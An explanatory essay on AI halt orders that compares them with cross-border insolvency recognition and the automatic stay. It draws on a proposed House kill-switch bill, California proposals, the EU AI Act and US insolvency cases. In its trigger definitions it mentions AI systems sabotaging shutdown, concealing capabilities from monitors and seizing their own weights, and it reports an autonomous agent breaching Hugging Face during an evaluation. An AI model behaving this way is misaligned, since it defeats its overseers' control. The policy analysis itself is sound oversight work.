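# Cross-border insolvency recognition and automatic stays as a model for AI halt orders

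## What are cross-border insolvency recognition and AI halt orders?

Cross-border insolvency recognition is the procedure a court in one country uses to accept an insolvency case opened in another and give it legal effect at home. Its main effect is a stay, a freeze that keeps creditors from seizing the failed company's local property. An AI halt order is a binding emergency order from a government to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system or its training. Insolvency recognition is a routine part of commercial law, while AI halt orders exist mostly in bills and recommendations. No published proposal appears to build a halt regime on insolvency law, so using it as a model is conjecture. The reason to try is that in both fields an authority in one country makes an urgent decision about a company, but part of what the decision has to control is in other countries.

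### Creditors, the race and the stay

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. National laws use one test or both. The people and organizations it owes money to are its creditors, such as banks, suppliers, employees with unpaid wages and the tax office. If a healthy company doesn't pay a creditor, the creditor can sue, win a judgment and have court officers seize a bank account or a machine. This works badly when the company doesn't have enough to pay everyone.

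Suppose a company owes ten creditors $10 million each and has property worth $60 million. If each creditor acts alone, the six quickest collect in full and the other four get nothing. All ten can see this coming, so even creditors willing to wait have a reason to sue early. The seizures may also destroy a business that could have recovered. For example, a haulage firm that loses its lorries to one creditor cannot earn the money to pay the others.

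An insolvency proceeding replaces this race with a collective process. A court appoints an administrator, or leaves the managers in charge under supervision. Creditors file their claims, and the company's property (or the income of the reorganized business) goes to them in an order of priority fixed by law. If the ten creditors rank equally, each gets $6 million. To allow time for this process, the stay temporarily bars creditors from suing the company or enforcing against its property, with some exceptions. In the United States the stay is automatic, so it takes effect by law when a bankruptcy case begins, without a separate order from a judge.

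If $20 million of the $60 million is in a second country, two creditors there can seize it and collect their $10 million each. The other eight share the remaining $40 million and get $5 million apiece. The home court can often do little about this. It enforces its orders through officers who have no authority abroad, and a foreign judge need not follow those orders unless local law requires it. The court does have some power over foreign creditors that do business in its country. American bankruptcy law covers the debtor's property wherever it is. A foreign bank with a New York branch has good reason to respect an American stay because an American court can penalize it, but a supplier with no business in the United States has little to fear from that court.

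### The Model Law and Chapter 15

Before the late 1990s most countries had no dedicated procedure for this situation. When the publisher Robert Maxwell's holding company collapsed in 1991, insolvency proceedings ran in London and New York at once, and the two courts had to approve an improvised agreement on who would do what. Elsewhere the representative of a foreign insolvency case might have to go through the slow formalities that apply to foreign judgments, while local creditors took the debtor's local assets.

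UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted its Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency on 30 May 1997 because, by its account, national laws had not kept pace with the growth in cross-border cases since the 1990s. This left proceedings uncoordinated and unpredictable, which UNCITRAL said reduced the value of troubled businesses and made them harder to rescue. A case is cross-border if the debtor has assets in more than one state, or if some of its creditors are from outside the state where the proceeding is held.

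A model law is a template statute. A UN body's adoption of it binds nobody, and unlike a treaty, it creates no obligations between states. Each legislature decides whether to enact it and may change the wording. Dozens of states have enacted this one. The drafters left each country's own insolvency rules alone, including the rules on who gets paid first, and wrote procedures only for access to the courts, recognition, relief and cooperation.

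Under the Model Law, a qualifying case abroad is a foreign proceeding, and the person authorized to run it and to ask other courts for help is the foreign representative. A main proceeding is one in the debtor's centre of main interests (COMI), the country where the debtor is really run. Recognition of a main proceeding brings an automatic stay. A non-main proceeding takes place where the debtor merely has an establishment, and any relief is at the court's discretion. A court may also grant interim relief while a request for recognition is pending.

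According to UNCITRAL, the Model Law itself specifies the relief that follows recognition, so the recognizing court applies neither the consequences the case would have under the foreign country's law nor the full set that a local case would bring. A judge who recognizes a Brazilian proceeding need not approve of Brazilian insolvency law in general, or know much about it.

The United States enacted the Model Law in 2005 as Chapter 15 of its Bankruptcy Code, as part of a much larger and mostly unrelated reform. Chapter 15 replaced a 1978 provision under which judges weighed a list of factors case by case when a foreign representative asked for help. It also directs American courts to consider the Model Law's international origin when they interpret the chapter, so that decisions in different countries stay reasonably consistent.

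A country that enacts the Model Law mainly sets rules for how its own courts treat foreign insolvency cases. Congress did this by passing Chapter 15, but it could not make a court in Paris or Seoul honour an American case. American cases are protected abroad only where other legislatures have passed their own rules. A country that wants its AI halt orders to work abroad would face the same limit.

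### AI halt orders in the United States

The most developed federal text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

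The bill would apply only to systems developed with computing power that costs more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. It would cover a company only if the company operates such a system (or a product that incorporates it), offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The bill would not cover personal, academic or non-commercial uses.

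A company above the thresholds would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The word "switch" is a little misleading, because officials would give the order and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency noted that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers.

The power to give orders begins with a "covered incident", and the definition has four branches:

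- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It escapes control in some other way, by pursuing a goal that nobody intended, for instance by gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

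Only the third branch requires deaths or economic damage, so the triggers are wider than the name of a catastrophe bill would suggest. But they are narrow in two other ways. The Secretary must determine that an incident *has occurred*, so a credible warning of one would not be enough for an order. The incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which gave the bill its urgency, began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so it is doubtful that the bill would have covered it.

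After an incident, the Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the department would have to consider graduated measures: throttling the system or its share of computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

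The company could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend, or "stay", the order. A stay in insolvency restrains creditors, whereas a stay here would restrain the government. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. The text does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer first, and it has no rule on whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime.

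Defying the order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. Both fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company just at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that amount after 25 days. The largest developers have annual revenues in the tens of billions, so their fines would take much longer to equal a year's revenue.

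The House bill lets the Secretary investigate outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law", but it has no provision for the recognition of an order abroad or for how American officials should respond to another government's halt order. The department includes affiliates when it adds up revenue, but the order goes only to "the covered entity at issue".

None of this is law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress convenes in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties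 for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

California is working on its own power to halt AI. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom convened four outside experts, and in November his administration published their advice in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, set baseline standards for developers, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

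The proposed order differs from the federal one chiefly in its timing. Officials could act before an incident if they had compelling evidence of an *imminent* catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to the summary of the report in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. The power is also a fallback, which Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes as available when the developer "cannot or will not" contain the system itself.

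Fast reporting matters for any such power, and California would require it sooner than the House bill. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. The House bill allows 15 days, which seems inconsistent with an appeal process measured in hours.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. Such an order would not create the shutdown power. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session in December was unlikely and expected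 the subject to pass to the new legislature in January. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

### The European power and the export-control route

The European Union already has a comparable power in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and providers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact. However, a model recalled from the European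 market could go on running for customers in other parts of the world. Legislators also did not design the procedure mainly for emergencies. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, which suits a compliance dispute better than a system that is out of control.

The US government took another route in the summer of 2026, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technology may go to which foreign recipients. They are long established and an agency already runs them, so the government needed no new AI statute. Suppliers within American jurisdiction have to obey them whatever other governments think. But export controls were written to control foreign access rather than to make a dangerous system stop. On their own, they give officials no general power to make a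 developer switch off a model that it runs in the United States for domestic users.

### When the developer and the computers are in different states

All of these powers work best against a company that the government can reach and that controls its own system. If the US government orders an American developer to stop running a model on rented servers in Norway, the developer can shut it down from California without involving Norwegian officials. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based in the state, so many cases might look like this.

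A halt order is difficult to enforce when the developer refuses to comply, has lost control of the system, or does not hold the machines it runs on. A cloud host in another country has contracts with its customers and duties under local law, and a foreign halt order is not part of that law. An affiliate abroad is a separate company whose directors answer to local courts. The government there may also want to keep the system running, for example if hospitals depend on it. California's advisers recognized part of this problem. They want developers to coordinate containment plans with cloud providers, but concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, Al Bayan's Arabic-language account of their report.

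Such arrangements already exist. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centers. The developer is in one state and the chips are in another, so a halt order from Beijing or Washington would need the consent of the government where the data center is located.

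In a cross-border insolvency, the foreign representative would go to the local court, and the judge would follow a statute passed years earlier. No such statute exists for AI halt orders. States could create a standing recognition regime by agreeing and enacting rules in advance, so that orders from listed foreign authorities take effect without fresh negotiation. The state that makes the order would be the issuing state, and the state asked to give it effect would be the receiving state. The analogy is imperfect because an insolvency stay restrains creditors and protects the company, whereas a halt order restrains the company itself, which has a strong incentive to resist. Whether states that accept each other's insolvency cases could be persuaded to accept each other's emergency orders on AI depends first on how recognition works when a court has to act quickly.

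## What happens between a request for recognition and the stay?

The automatic stay takes effect only when a court recognizes the foreign proceeding. Until then the foreign representative depends on the filed papers and any temporary orders the judge makes. In Chapter 15, Congress kept the Model Law's order and numbering, so Article 15 corresponds to section 1515 and Article 22 to section 1522.

In a hypothetical case, a seafood exporter in country A fails with debts of $100 million and property worth $40 million, including $9 million in New York bank accounts and a $4 million warehouse of frozen fish in New Jersey. A court in country A opens an insolvency case and appoints an administrator. An American packaging supplier has already won a $3 million judgment against the exporter and is about to collect it from the New York accounts. If all creditors rank equally, the supplier's share is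 40 cents on the dollar, or $1.2 million. If it collects from the bank before the administrator reaches a U.S. court, it gets the full $3 million.

### Getting into court

Under Article 9 of the Model Law (section 1509), the administrator may apply directly to an American court. The older route was a letter rogatory, a formal request for help from one court to another, which UNCITRAL (2022) calls time-consuming in its guide for judges. Under Article 10 (section 1510), applying does not by itself give the court power over the administrator, or over the exporter's property and business abroad, for any other purpose.

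In the United States, a foreign representative also needs recognition to get full access to other courts. In *Managing the Chapter 15 Cross-Border Insolvency Case*, Adler (2014) explains to fellow bankruptcy judges that a recognized representative can sue and can apply to other federal and state courts, which must then grant comity or cooperation. Comity is the respect that one country's courts show to another country's official acts. Without recognition, a representative can do little more in those courts than collect a debt owed to the company, such as an unpaid invoice.

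The application can be short. Under Article 15 and section 1515, the administrator files a certified copy of the decision that opened the case and made the appointment, or a certificate from the foreign court confirming both. If neither is available, the court can accept other evidence. The administrator must also list every other known foreign insolvency proceeding against the exporter. The Model Law leaves translation to the court's discretion, but section 1515 requires an English version of the main documents. According to Adler, the petition must name the country where the debtor has its COMI. It should also state that the debtor has a residence, a business or property in the United States, because in 2013 the federal appeals court in New York applied that general condition of American bankruptcy law to Chapter 15. The warehouse and the bank accounts satisfy this condition.

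Article 16 and section 1516 then reduce most of what the administrator has to prove. The judge may presume that the documents are authentic, even without the official stamps that foreign papers often need. If the decision from country A indicates that the case is a foreign proceeding and that the administrator is its representative, the judge may presume that too. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the country of the exporter's registered office counts as its COMI. So in an undisputed case, an entry in a company register can be enough to make the proceeding a main one.

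These presumptions do not bind the judge. Bernstein (2008), in *In Re Oversight & Control Commission of Avánzit, S.A*, held that the court may still examine the facts and that the representative bears the burden of establishing recognition. Adler describes a case in which the judge demanded 21 categories of further information before deciding whether the COMI of an investment fund, Basis Yield Alpha, was where the petition claimed.

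### Protection while the court decides

In an ordinary American bankruptcy the stay begins when the case is filed, but filing a Chapter 15 petition does not freeze anything. The court must normally give at least 21 days' notice of the recognition hearing, and the packaging supplier could empty a bank account in much less time.

Under Article 19 and section 1519, the judge may grant interim relief from the moment of filing if the debtor's property or the creditors' interests need urgent protection. The judge can stop creditors from seizing property, freeze transfers, order witnesses to answer questions about the debtor's affairs, or give the representative control of perishable or endangered property. In the example, the administrator would ask for an order against the supplier and for control of the warehouse, where the fish will spoil if nobody pays the electricity bill. Interim orders lapse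 when the court decides on recognition, unless the judge extends them. The judge may refuse an order that would interfere with a main proceeding elsewhere.

American courts have disagreed about what an applicant must show to get interim relief. Section 1519 refers to the standards for an injunction, which usually require the applicant to show a likelihood of success and harm that a later award could not repair, or else serious legal questions and a balance of hardship in its favour. Adler, describing the law at the end of 2013, found one court that applied those standards to every kind of interim relief. Another applied them only to injunctions and held that a judge could provisionally impose the automatic stay without applying them. The disagreement may not matter much to the seafood administrator, because by Adler's account irreparable harm generally exists whenever local creditors try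 to enforce claims against a foreign debtor's assets to the detriment of other creditors.

UNCITRAL adds that judges should consider how likely recognition is. It also describes a New Zealand case, *Williams v Simpson*, in which the trustee of an English bankruptcy obtained a search warrant before recognition for a property where the debtor might have been concealing assets. The trustee then asked to question several people about who owned the items found there. The court refused because the items were already secure and the question of ownership could wait.

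A judge may also decline to act before hearing the other side, as happened in Avánzit. Avánzit, a Spanish telecommunications company, had sought protection from its creditors in a Madrid proceeding in 2002. It had $25 million on deposit with a Peruvian bank, BNPP Andes, which kept the money to offset debts it said the company owed. In November 2007 the commission overseeing Avánzit's repayment of creditors petitioned for recognition in New York and asked for a freeze without notice to the bank. The court refused to order the freeze without notice. Once the bank had appeared, the two sides agreed on an injunction that barred further collection until the recognition decision but let their existing lawsuit in Peru continue.

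This interval is probably the most instructive part of the procedure for AI halt orders. A state that issues a halt order would want other countries to give it effect within hours, but insolvency law provides no automatic protection that early. In the first days, protection depends on a judge who can refuse it and may have read only one side's papers. A halt regime modelled on the automatic stay alone would therefore lack the faster form of protection.

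### A short list of conditions

Section 1517 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* requires the court to recognize a foreign case, after notice and a hearing, if it is a main or non-main proceeding, the foreign representative is a person or body, and the petition meets the requirements for its contents. Article 17 of the Model Law has a similar list, which also requires that the application has gone to the right court. Even if a case meets the conditions, the court can refuse recognition under the public policy exception, but only in exceptional circumstances. The court must decide "at the earliest possible time", which UNCITRAL says can mean days for a simple application and months for a contested one.

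The seafood exporter's case qualifies for recognition on the documents. A court in Country A supervises the case, the exporter's registered office is in Country A, nobody has produced evidence that the company was run from elsewhere, and the administrator has the order of appointment.

The list omits much of what a judge would ordinarily want to know. The court does not ask whether the exporter ought to have gone into insolvency, whether the judge in country A applied that country's law correctly, or whether this administrator was a good choice. UNCITRAL says explicitly that the Model Law has no provision for the receiving court to consider whether the foreign case was correctly commenced. In *Gerova*, creditors objected that the order opening the foreign case was under appeal, but the American court held that recognition does not require a final order. If the supplier thinks the exporter's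 insolvency is a sham, its main remedy is in the courts of country A. It could raise bad faith in New York, but in *Creative Finance* the American court found no precedent for applying the public policy exception solely because the debtors had misbehaved.

The questions stay narrow even when a creditor fights recognition, as BNPP Andes did. The bank argued that the Spanish case had stopped being a foreign proceeding in January 2004, when the Madrid court approved Avánzit's repayment plan, the court's trustees left and the company resumed managing itself. Bernstein disagreed because repaying debts is part of a reorganization, and the payments were due to continue until February 2010. Until then the Spanish court would oversee them and settle disputes about the plan, and Avánzit faced liquidation if it failed to pay. The bank also complained that it had received no notice of the Spanish order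 authorizing the New York petition. Bernstein replied that it had not shown that the Spanish court lacked the power to appoint a representative. He granted recognition, although the fight over the $25 million had by then gone through courts in two other countries. He had to decide whether Spain still had a qualifying case, but not who should get the money.

In a study cited by Adler, the law professor Jay Westbrook found that more than 92 percent of the Chapter 15 cases filed by the end of January 2012 received the recognition they requested. That figure is old and partly reflects lawyers' choices, since few would pay to file a petition that plainly fails the test. But it fits the description of recognition as a nearly mechanical step.

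Under a similar rule for AI halt orders, a court in the receiving state would check who issued the order and whether it was of the agreed kind, but not whether the system was really dangerous. Governments might well object to this. Insolvency judges can ask so little at the recognition stage partly because they can ask much more later, when the representative wants something beyond a freeze.

### A local stay

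Under Article 20, recognition of a main proceeding automatically stops individual lawsuits and other proceedings about the debtor's assets and debts, as well as enforcement against those assets. It also suspends the debtor's right to transfer or pledge them. Local law sets the exceptions. The packaging supplier can no longer collect from the New York accounts, and the administrator doesn't have to show urgency or hardship to stop it from doing so.

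The freeze that the supplier faces comes from American law. Country A's law might hold off secured lenders (those with a claim, such as a mortgage, on a particular asset) for six months or not at all. The effects of Article 20 of the Model Law apply either way, because their purpose is to give everyone time to organize an orderly case. The American version goes beyond the relief that the Model Law specifies. Section 1520 applies section 362, the automatic stay from domestic bankruptcy, to the debtor's property in the United States.

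Other countries have made their own changes. Mexico's stay stops enforcement but lets creditors continue their lawsuits. Japan and South Korea made none of the relief automatic and leave it to the court in each case. An administrator who obtains recognition in four countries may therefore hold four different freezes, each written by the local legislature and familiar to local judges. Foreign AI halt orders might likewise be easier to accept if each receiving state could attach consequences from its own law. But the same order would then have stronger effects in some countries than in others. This is tolerable for a company's bank accounts, but less so for an AI system that can move to the country with the weakest version.

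Section 1520 also allows the seafood administrator to run the exporter's American business, so the administrator can keep the warehouse cold and sell the fish. These powers cover only property within the United States. If the administrator had come from a country where the exporter had only a sales office with staff, the proceeding would have been non-main and none of this relief would have been automatic. The judge could still have granted a stay, but only for assets that belonged in that proceeding.

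### Relief that the judge has to weigh

The administrator has now stopped the supplier but still cannot send the $9 million to country A. Sending it requires a separate request under Article 21 and section 1521, which let the court grant "any appropriate relief" necessary to protect the debtor's assets or the creditors' interests. The listed measures include extending the stay, gathering evidence, and entrusting local assets to the representative. For more unusual requests, Adler says the judge should look first at the relief that section 1521 lists, then at whether the request is otherwise "appropriate" under that section, and only then at "additional assistance" under section 1507, where comity is the central consideration.

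Under Article 22 the judge must be satisfied that the interests of creditors and other interested persons, including the debtor, are adequately protected. Section 1522 replaces "adequately" with "sufficiently" because "adequate protection" already has a technical meaning in American bankruptcy law, concerning secured creditors. In a case about a French boat company, SNP, an American appellate court identified three elements of sufficient protection: just treatment of all claimants, protection of local claimants against prejudice and inconvenience when they claim abroad, and a distribution that substantially follows the order of payment under local law. The court ruled that a judge could ask whether the French process protected foreign creditors in general, but not what the Canadian creditor who had objected would receive.

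In the seafood exporter's case, the judge would ask whether the packaging supplier can file its claim from the United States and whether it ranks equally with similar creditors in country A. If so, the judge can probably let the money go there. In *Atlas Shipping*, a court sent funds in American bank accounts to the representative of a Danish bankruptcy, even though creditors had already attached the accounts. Those creditors remained free to assert their rights in Denmark. If country A paid its own citizens first, the judge could refuse the transfer or allow it on conditions such as a bond. The supplier can also ask the judge to modify or end the relief later.

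Protection for local interests can change the outcome of a large case. A German insolvency trustee wanted to use German law to reject licences that allowed Samsung and others to use the debtor's American patents. The appeal court upheld the bankruptcy court's ruling for the licensees. The bankruptcy court had weighed both sides' interests and found that the licensees needed the protection that American bankruptcy law gives licence holders.

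A Canadian case that reached a New York court in November 2009 shows the contrast between recognition and relief most clearly. Canada's market for asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt, had frozen in August 2007, and an Ontario court later approved a plan to restructure about C$32 billion of it. The plan released banks and other participants from almost all private lawsuits connected with that market, although they were not in insolvency proceedings. The banks had made the releases a condition of their help. A representative of the Canadian case asked the New York court to recognize the case and enforce the plan, including the releases, in the United States.

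In *In re Metcalfe & Mansfield Alternative Investments*, Judge Glenn dealt with recognition in one sentence, calling it clear, and spent the rest of his opinion on the releases in the Canadian plan. Nobody had objected to them in time, but he had raised the matter himself at the first hearing and told the representative's lawyers to brief it, because an American court might not have been able to approve such broad releases in a case of its own. As the law firm Cadwalader reads the decision, the question was whether comity supported enforcement, not whether the same relief was available under American law. According to UNCITRAL, what mattered was that the Canadian procedures met fundamental American standards of fairness. Of the noteholders who voted, 96 percent had approved the plan, and the Ontario Court of Appeal had upheld it unanimously. The plan also left regulators free to act and had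 allowed claims for certain express frauds within a deadline. Glenn enforced the Canadian orders in full.

In 2012 a federal appeals court refused to enforce third-party releases in the restructuring of Vitro, a Mexican company, even though the Mexican proceeding had been recognized. According to Adler, the court found that the relief was not comparable to what the Bankruptcy Code offers. UNCITRAL attributes the result partly to the facts of the case and notes that the court cited Metcalfe with approval. Still, both foreign proceedings met the same test for recognition, and courts enforced similar releases in Metcalfe but not in Vitro.

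English judges have been stricter about money judgments. In *Rubin v Eurofinance*, the UK Supreme Court refused to use the Model Law to enforce an American judgment against third parties who, under English rules, were outside the American court's jurisdiction. UNCITRAL has since published a separate model law on insolvency-related judgments. One of its clauses provides that relief under Article 21 of the original Model Law includes enforcing such judgments.

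The distinction continues after recognition. Opponents of a Mexican proceeding, *Cozumel Caribe*, asked a New York court to end its American recognition, partly because they objected to rulings by the lower Mexican courts. Weil, another law firm, reports that the court upheld recognition and left that complaint to the Mexican appeal courts. But it also held that the company would need separate approval for each Mexican order it wanted to use in the United States, because some orders in a case may not deserve comity.

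Less is known about how often judges grant requests at this stage. The few earlier empirical studies had mostly concerned recognition, so *When Deference Makes a Difference* (Weinberg Crocco, 2019) examined pleadings and decisions in 129 Chapter 15 cases. The high recognition rate does not by itself show that courts routinely do what foreign representatives ask, because recognition is the easier half of the procedure.

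### When the foreign case changes

Under Article 18 and section 1518, the foreign representative must promptly tell the court about any substantial change in the foreign case or in his or her appointment, and about any other foreign proceeding he or she learns of. A weakness of this duty is that the representative may leave office when the foreign case ends. In *Yakushiji*, a Japanese court had accepted a company's recovery plan and the officers who had represented the case resigned. The Australian court that had recognized the case held that the companies themselves could appropriately give the notice.

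A court can modify or end recognition if the grounds for it were missing from the start or have ceased to exist. Judges are reluctant to do this, and Jones Day's *New York Bankruptcy Court Denies Motion to Terminate Chapter 15 Recognition* (2026) reports a recent refusal. Congress also added a requirement to section 1517, absent from the Model Law, that the court first give due weight to possible prejudice to parties that have relied on the recognition.

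Suppose an appeal court in country A cancels the seafood exporter's insolvency case while the New York case is still open. The administrator must report this, and the judge can then end recognition and the stay, so the packaging supplier could go back to the bank. But a wholesaler may have already bought the fish from the administrator, and the judge would have to consider the wholesaler's position first.

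## What does the automatic stay stop, and what does it leave running?

Once the New York court recognizes the case from country A, section 362 protects the seafood exporter's American property. Congress wrote that section in 1978 for domestic bankruptcies, and it is the fullest statement of what the stay forbids.

Section 362(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code bars anyone from starting or continuing a lawsuit over a debt from before the case, enforcing a judgment already won, taking control of the debtor's property, or creating or enforcing a lien (a secured lender's claim on an asset). It also bars them from cancelling a debt owed to the company against one the company owes, or trying to collect in any other way. So the packaging supplier should stop even sending demand letters, and the bank that holds the accounts cannot use the money in them to repay its own loan. The stay applies to "all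 entities", which includes governments and people who have never appeared in the case.

Section 362(b) lists more than two dozen exceptions to the stay. Criminal prosecutions, tax audits and many family-law cases continue. Parties to swaps and certain other financial contracts may close out their positions, and section 362(o) forbids courts and agencies to stop them. Hospitals, power companies and others that depend on an AI system would probably ask for similar exemptions from a halt order. The U.S. House bill exempts no such sector, but the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability.

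A creditor can also ask the judge to lift the stay "for cause", for example because its collateral is losing value and nobody is compensating the creditor for the loss. If the request concerns property, the stay ends for that creditor after 30 days unless the court orders it to continue. The party that wants to keep the stay must prove most of the disputed points. Under the House bill, by contrast, a developer remains under the order if it asks for reconsideration and gets no reply.

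### Property within the United States

Section 1520 applies section 362 to the debtor and to its property "within the territorial jurisdiction of the United States". Chapter 15 of the U.S. Code (2014) defines this as physical property located in the country and intangible property that other American law treats as located there, including anything a creditor could seize through an American court. The stay therefore covers the exporter's bank accounts and frozen fish, but not its processing plant in country A or a cargo waiting in Rotterdam.

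The wording could mean that nobody anywhere may sue the exporter, even though the protection of its property ends at the border. Judge Peck (2010) had to decide whether it does in *In re JSC BTA Bank*. BTA, a bank in Kazakhstan, had borrowed $20 million from the Swiss branch of a French bank, BIC-BRED, to finance an entertainment complex in Moscow. After BTA defaulted, BIC-BRED began an arbitration in Geneva. BTA's representative obtained recognition in New York in March 2010, then asked the court to hold BIC-BRED in contempt for continuing the arbitration. The recognition order, which followed a draft by the representative's lawyers, said that the stay protected BTA "worldwide".

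Peck conceded that the grammar of section 1520 gave the representative some support, but he denied the motion. On the representative's reading, the Kazakh court running the main case would have needed the New York court's permission to do anything that affected BTA. Peck concluded that the stay protects the debtor within the United States for all purposes, but may extend to proceedings abroad only where needed to protect the debtor's American property. The Geneva arbitration concerned a loan with no connection to the United States, so BIC-BRED had not breached the stay.

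Other rules also limit the stay. Section 1520(b) preserves a creditor's right to sue abroad as far as necessary to keep its claim alive. The representative cannot easily avoid the limits by opening a full American case after recognition, because section 1528 restricts such a case mainly to assets in the United States (U.S. Code, *11 USC 1528*). Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit* (2025) reports that in *Black Gold* (2024), a federal appeals court held that reversing a wrongful refusal of recognition does not backdate the stay to the filing of the petition.

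The territorial limit may make governments more willing to recognize foreign AI halt orders, because their courts would only have to control what happens on their own territory. But each recognition would stop only the part of the system in that country, so the issuing state would need recognition in every country where a copy of the model was running.

### A worldwide stay in Gold & Honey

American courts apply the stay much more widely in a full bankruptcy case. The debtor's property forms an "estate" that includes assets "wherever located and by whomever held", and the courts treat the stay as protecting all of it. A dispute over an Israeli jewellery factory shows how much protection the stay gives when the foreign court doesn't agree.

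Gold & Honey consisted of a New York partnership and an Israeli company that designed jewellery and made its components in Israel. In March 2008 its lender, First International Bank of Israel (FIBI), raised the business's credit line to $16 million. By late July FIBI had seized most of the business's assets and asked a Tel Aviv court to appoint a receiver to take charge of the property for the lender. The court refused FIBI's emergency requests. On 23 September Gold & Honey filed for Chapter 11, the American reorganization procedure, in New York.

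FIBI continued its case in Israel. On 6 October the American court confirmed that the stay covered the debtors' property worldwide and warned the bank that it proceeded at its own peril. The Israeli judge declined to give that order effect. He accepted that an American court could make an order about assets everywhere, but noted that it could not control property abroad without help from local courts. He also pointed out that the debtors had not properly registered the order in Israel, questioned whether they belonged in an American bankruptcy at all, and thought that a single court should be in charge. At the end of November he appointed two permanent receivers, one of whom was FIBI's lawyer.

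The receivers then asked a New York court for recognition under Chapter 15. Judge Trust (2009) refused in *In re Gold & Honey, Ltd*. A foreign proceeding has to be collective, and the receivership mainly served one creditor. Recognition would also have rewarded a deliberate breach of the stay. He observed that if he granted it, any creditor could copy FIBI and seize assets outside the United States.

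However, Trust also lifted the stay on property in Israel from then on and left the Israeli court to decide the parties' rights there. Most of the relevant assets were in Israel and were worth far less than the debts. By then Gold & Honey no longer did business in Israel and had no prospect of reorganizing. FIBI had lost almost every legal point in New York, but the worldwide stay had not stopped it from taking control of the factory's assets.

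### What a breach costs

Trust relied on precedents under which acts that violate the stay are generally void, so a creditor who seizes American property in breach of the stay can expect to have to return it. The injured party can also ask the court to hold the creditor in contempt. Section 362(k) gives individuals a right to damages for a wilful breach, including punitive damages where appropriate, but many courts require companies to use contempt instead.

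All these remedies depend on the court having power over the offender. An American judge can declare a receiver's appointment in Tel Aviv void, but the receiver keeps control of the factory until an Israeli judge agrees. A contempt fine has little effect on a company with no American assets unless its own courts will collect it. BIC-BRED had no American staff and no significant American connection beyond an account with a correspondent bank, and it argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over it.

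FIBI was more exposed. It had no American branch, but it did extensive business with the United States, and Trust found enough of a connection for the debtors' lawsuit against it to continue. The ruling came in July 2009, ten months after the stay began. Penalties that late can still compensate creditors, but they would be much less useful against a foreign data center that ignored an AI halt order, because the system would have kept running in the meantime.

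### What happens to the company itself

The larger difficulty with the analogy is that the company usually keeps operating under the stay. The exporter can still buy fish, pay staff and take orders. Most of the prohibitions concern old debts, partly so that new suppliers will still deal with the exporter.

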